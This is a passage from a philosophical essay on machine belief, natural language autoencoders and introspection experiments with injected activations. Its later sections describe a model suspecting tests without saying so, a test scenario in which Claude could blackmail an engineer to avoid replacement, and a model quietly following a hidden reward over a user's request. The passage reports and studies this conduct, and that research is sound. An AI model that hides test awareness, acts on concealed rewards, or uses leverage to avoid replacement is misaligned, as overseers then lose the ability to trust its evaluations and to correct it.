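Whether any of this amounts to belief and desire depends partly on the theory. For interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett, a system's beliefs and desires must explain its behaviour well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents meet this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, mainly because they write about language models in general, whose behaviour may be too unstable to meet it. For an interpretationist, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence of belief, at least in capable models and for the kinds of decision they tested.

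Representationalists also require internal states that have content and cause behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models clearly represent things. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Chalmers reports that when researchers change the activations for a square, the model chooses moves that suit the altered board, which is evidence that it uses this information. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether such states guide behaviour reliably enough to be beliefs.

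Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for beliefs and desires is easier to make for language agents, because these agents' memories and goals are English sentences that help determine what they do. A critic could reply that these sentences get their meaning from English speakers, just as a shopping list does. But if a list regularly controlled what a system bought, a representationalist who cares about causal role would have some reason to count it as a belief or desire.

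Functionalists disagree about what defines the roles of belief and desire. Lewis thought that common sense defines them, and the designers of language agents gave the agents' files very similar roles. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore conclude that this kind of functionalism more or less directly implies that the agents have beliefs and desires. Other functionalists take the roles from scientific theories of human psychology. They may deny that language agents have either, because the agents' internal organisation is so different from ours.

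On some theories, conscious experience also matters. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, so a system with the right behaviour but no experiences would be a borderline case of belief. According to the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when the thing wanted seems to be happening. If language agents cannot feel anything, they have no desires on this theory, even if they plan well.

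Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if intelligent aliens arrived on Earth, we could know that they had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious. This is persuasive if "belief" and "desire" mean whatever explains the aliens' actions. Someone who accepts the hedonic theory can answer that we would be assuming that the aliens enjoyed getting what they wanted, as we do with other people.

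## A language model's activations translated into English

A truth probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a method that turns an activation into a few short passages of English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. The passages may mention anything from the topic of a text to a rhyme the model is about to use. If they are accurate, they supply part of the thought log that Chalmers hopes for.

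### From numbers to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. Here the compressed form is a piece of text:

1. Researchers run a language model on some text and record its activation, h, at one word and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
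3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the average squared distance between the two lists:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

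share of variance recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), its reconstruction is (2, 1), and the average activation is (1, 0). The activation's squared distance is 1 from the reconstruction and 5 from the average, so the share recovered for this activation is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The trained systems recovered between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related to what the activation means. Gibberish would work just as well if the reconstructor could turn it back into the right numbers. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the reconstructions improved.

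They therefore prepared both copies before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This preparation alone recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to what it had learned from the summaries. But Opus 4.5 had seen only the text, not the activations, so the summaries were informed guesses.

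The researchers also tested whether the two copies shared a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them, or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the copies were not relying much on exact wording. This test might still miss a consistent misdescription. If the verbaliser always wrote "mouse" when the model was representing a rabbit, and the reconstructor had learned this, the French word "souris" might work just as well.

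Many of the descriptions' claims about the text are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The descriptions got broad themes right more often than details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Anyone can check claims about a text by reading it, but claims about what the model is planning or assuming need a different kind of check.

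### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

One such check used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get a difference, Δ. They then replaced the model's own activation at the line break with

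h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the change relative to h. Adding a vector to a model's activations in this way is called steering. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The change may simply have made the model more likely to mention mice, but that explanation fits another experiment less well. A formula in the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although descriptions of its activations did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often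 than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit did not contain the answer they wanted. However, the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus 4.6.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) draws a weaker conclusion. The edited words may affect the model much as a sentence in its instructions would. The state evidently influences which number the model chooses, but it might be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency to produce even numbers.

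### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld object more generally that the training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description that associates an activation with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words. If so, deleting the remark about bad news would not make the reconstruction any worse. Replacing it with the false remark that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only if the new words happened to change the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish the versions, because only the original predicts that suppressing the state would make the model blunter. Šekrst and Geld compare the verbaliser to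 a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him but may be wrong about what he did.

They are right that a good score does not show that a description is true. But the score can depend on what a description says about a state's role, so they go too far in concluding that it is completely insensitive to this. Suppose the model reads an apology in a novel in one case and is about to give someone bad test results in another. The two activations may reflect the same vocabulary but differ in other ways. If the verbaliser mentions softening bad news only in the test results case, the two activations are easier for the reconstructor to distinguish, which improves the score.

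It could get the same score by mentioning social class only in the case of the test results, once the reconstructor had learned the pattern. So the score rewards consistent distinctions even if their labels are wrong. The main reason to expect the right labels is that both copies already knew English and started from plausible summaries.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims worsened them more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened them more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were unreliable for individual texts. Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect these results if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is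 about Korean history.

I think this reply succeeds. The experiment also could not have tested the bad news example, because the deleted claims were all about the text, not what the model was doing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises a related problem with reversing a claim instead of deleting it. The effect on the reconstruction can differ from the model's own sensitivity to the same reversal.

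The steering results are better evidence because they show what the model does. If the state at the line break is a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", changing it should change the rhyme, and it often did. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They recommend steering as a routine check on claims about what a state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means, so the two sides disagree less than the title of Šekrst and Geld's paper suggests.

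Steering, like interchange interventions, can produce the predicted effect by a route the model does not normally use. When the researchers replaced the entire activation at the line break with the reconstructed "mouse" version, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The model may also store the plan in other layers or at other words. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

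Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found more direct evidence that a better score does not always mean a more useful description. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and checked whether the description of its activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible method. The descriptions mentioned one increasingly often early in training, but less often later, even though the reconstructions were still improving.

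Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, did not help to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour; a reader who had only the transcript did just as well. This result supports Šekrst and Geld, since someone who knew what a state did should be able to make some predictions of this kind. But it could also mean that a single activation contains little information about what the model would do in other circumstances.

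The descriptions are better at revealing information that a model has but cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays by people with nine native languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. Its answers were more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Bazzani and Mossing could check the answers because they knew each writer's native language.

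Descriptions of a model's activations can also suggest where to look for independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. They led researchers to training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

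### Suspicion of being tested

Independent evidence is harder to find when the question is whether a model suspects something. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in invented situations where it could cause harm. In one, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair, and the test is whether Claude will blackmail him. If Claude behaves well only because it recognises the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

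In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about being tested. But a description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from 50 random places in each of Claude's responses. Another model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. At least one did in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement of the method, gives a figure of 26 per cent for a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1 per cent for real conversations.

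Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can observe what the model believes. They therefore checked the measure indirectly, by changing things that ought to make the model more or less suspicious:

| Change | Signs of awareness in the descriptions |
|---|---|
| tests instead of ordinary use | more common in many of the tests |
| adding a vector derived from a statement that the model is being tested | more common in all six evaluations |
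| subtracting the same vector | less common in all six |
| rewriting the prompts to be more realistic | less common or unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be chance |

Šekrst and Geld object that a state that registered only that a prompt looked artificial, or was formatted like a benchmark, would respond to these changes in the same way. The measure detected awareness in two of 50 programming sessions from inside Anthropic, and in both, Claude was helping to design evaluations, not taking one. This supports their objection, because it suggests that the measure responds at least partly to the topic of testing. Chalmers had the same worry about methods that detect only active concepts.

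The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Claude's writing than in the descriptions of its activations. Even descriptions of activations right next to a written statement of suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests, not to estimate how suspicious a model is.

A more decisive experiment would use cases where being tested and looking like a test differ. For example, a real student might paste an exam question into a conversation, or a test might imitate a customer's untidy request. Researchers could also check whether the state affects what the model does, since acting on a state is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. The results so far are good evidence that Claude registers something about tests that it does not mention, but weaker evidence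 that it believes it is being tested.

In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to a complete account of how networks work and more to safety research that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. The team does not think these monitors are reliable enough to be the main defence, but they can still help people choose which conversations to examine.

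### Inserting a thought

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested might prompt it to work out an answer it had not already reached, and that the model might not answer honestly. It would also be hard to tell whether its answer depended on its internal states at all, because models learn from human writing how people talk about their thoughts.

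Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, approached this problem by changing the internal state and seeing whether the model's report changed too. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activation just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activation for requests about other words. The result is a vector for bread.
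2. The prompt told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that they would do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of its answer.
4. The question was whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could have inferred the injection from its own words. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials across 50 different words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

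To check whether the vectors made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no". The model did not say "yes" more often. In another version, the model could talk about any concept if it detected no injection, so it could talk about bread without reporting one. The success rate was still 18 per cent.

Even successful reports may contain invented details. When Lindsey injected a vector derived from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1's output correctly linked it to loudness or shouting, but also described it as "overly intense", which the experiment provides no evidence for.

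Another experiment shows how a report can depend on an earlier internal state and still be wrong. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its answer. Asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector afterwards did not have this effect. The model's answer apparently depended on something like a record of what it had been about to say, which Lindsey had altered.

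### Detecting a thought or something unusual?

Other researchers have reproduced parts of the main result. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. They think the ability comes mostly from the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, detected 0.3 per cent of injections at first, but 39.2 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about injections.

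Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested open models with 821 injected concepts. The models could detect that something had happened but often named the wrong concept, so detecting an injection and identifying its content may depend on different mechanisms.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without an injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept.

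Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often mistook manipulated prompts for injections when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection". When Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama's answers were close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B could also tell injections from normal trials, but not from manipulated prompts. Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used.

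These results suggest that the open models detect that something is odd without detecting that someone has changed their activations. The results don't rule out that the models have some access to their own states. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system might register what one of its states is about without registering where the state came from. People can also be unsure whether they came up with an idea themselves or someone suggested it to them.

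Singh and colleagues also think that introspection in the full sense requires a state that represents another of the system's states. Accurate reports alone cannot establish that a system has such a state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number was too high, and its reports would often be accurate without its needing to represent any activation as altered. Lindsey sets a similar requirement and accepts that the experiments give only indirect evidence that the models meet it.

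### What can the experimenter check?

Lindsey knows which vector was injected, into which layer and on which trials. If the model reports a thought about bread when the injected vector represented the ocean, the report is wrong, however confident it sounds. Nobody had a record like this for checking the entries of Wittgenstein's diarist.

But the injection is public, since other researchers can inspect the vector and repeat the trial. In this respect the experiment is more like the diarist's later use of a manometer. The phrase "injected thought about bread" gets its meaning from ordinary English and from the prompt's explanation of what researchers might do. Something inside the model enables it to use the phrase correctly, just as a sensation enabled the diarist to report a rise in her blood pressure. The experiment checks whether the model uses the phrase correctly, and this check would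 work the same way if the model had no experiences.

This check can't show whether a model has correctly named a random or reversed vector, because nobody knows what such vectors represent, if anything. When Lindsey injected 100 random vectors at a high strength, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 of them, and it was right that something had been injected. But models given random or reversed vectors also claimed to notice specific things, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", and nobody can say whether those names were right.

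Even for the bread vector, the label comes from the prompts Lindsey used to make the vector. Lindsey warns that a vector may also have other meanings for the model. Calling the answer "bread" correct therefore assumes that a vector derived from requests about bread still represents bread when added to different activations. What the model goes on to say when steered with the vector supports this assumption.

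Whether anything private remains unchecked depends on what determines a state's content. If its causes and effects do, a model's representation of bread is a fact about its activations and their connections, and Lindsey's experiment can check a report about what the model represents. According to the theory of phenomenal intentionality, content depends on what it is like to be in a state. If there is something it is like to be the model, neither the vector nor the report shows what it is like.

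Models do not encounter injections during training, so success in these experiments may also be a poor guide to how well they report ordinary states, which nobody has planted. For an ordinary state, researchers have no record of an injection to check the report against. They could compare the report with a translation of the activation. But if a model denies suspecting a test and the translation mentions one, either could be wrong, and researchers could not tell which from a good reconstruction score.
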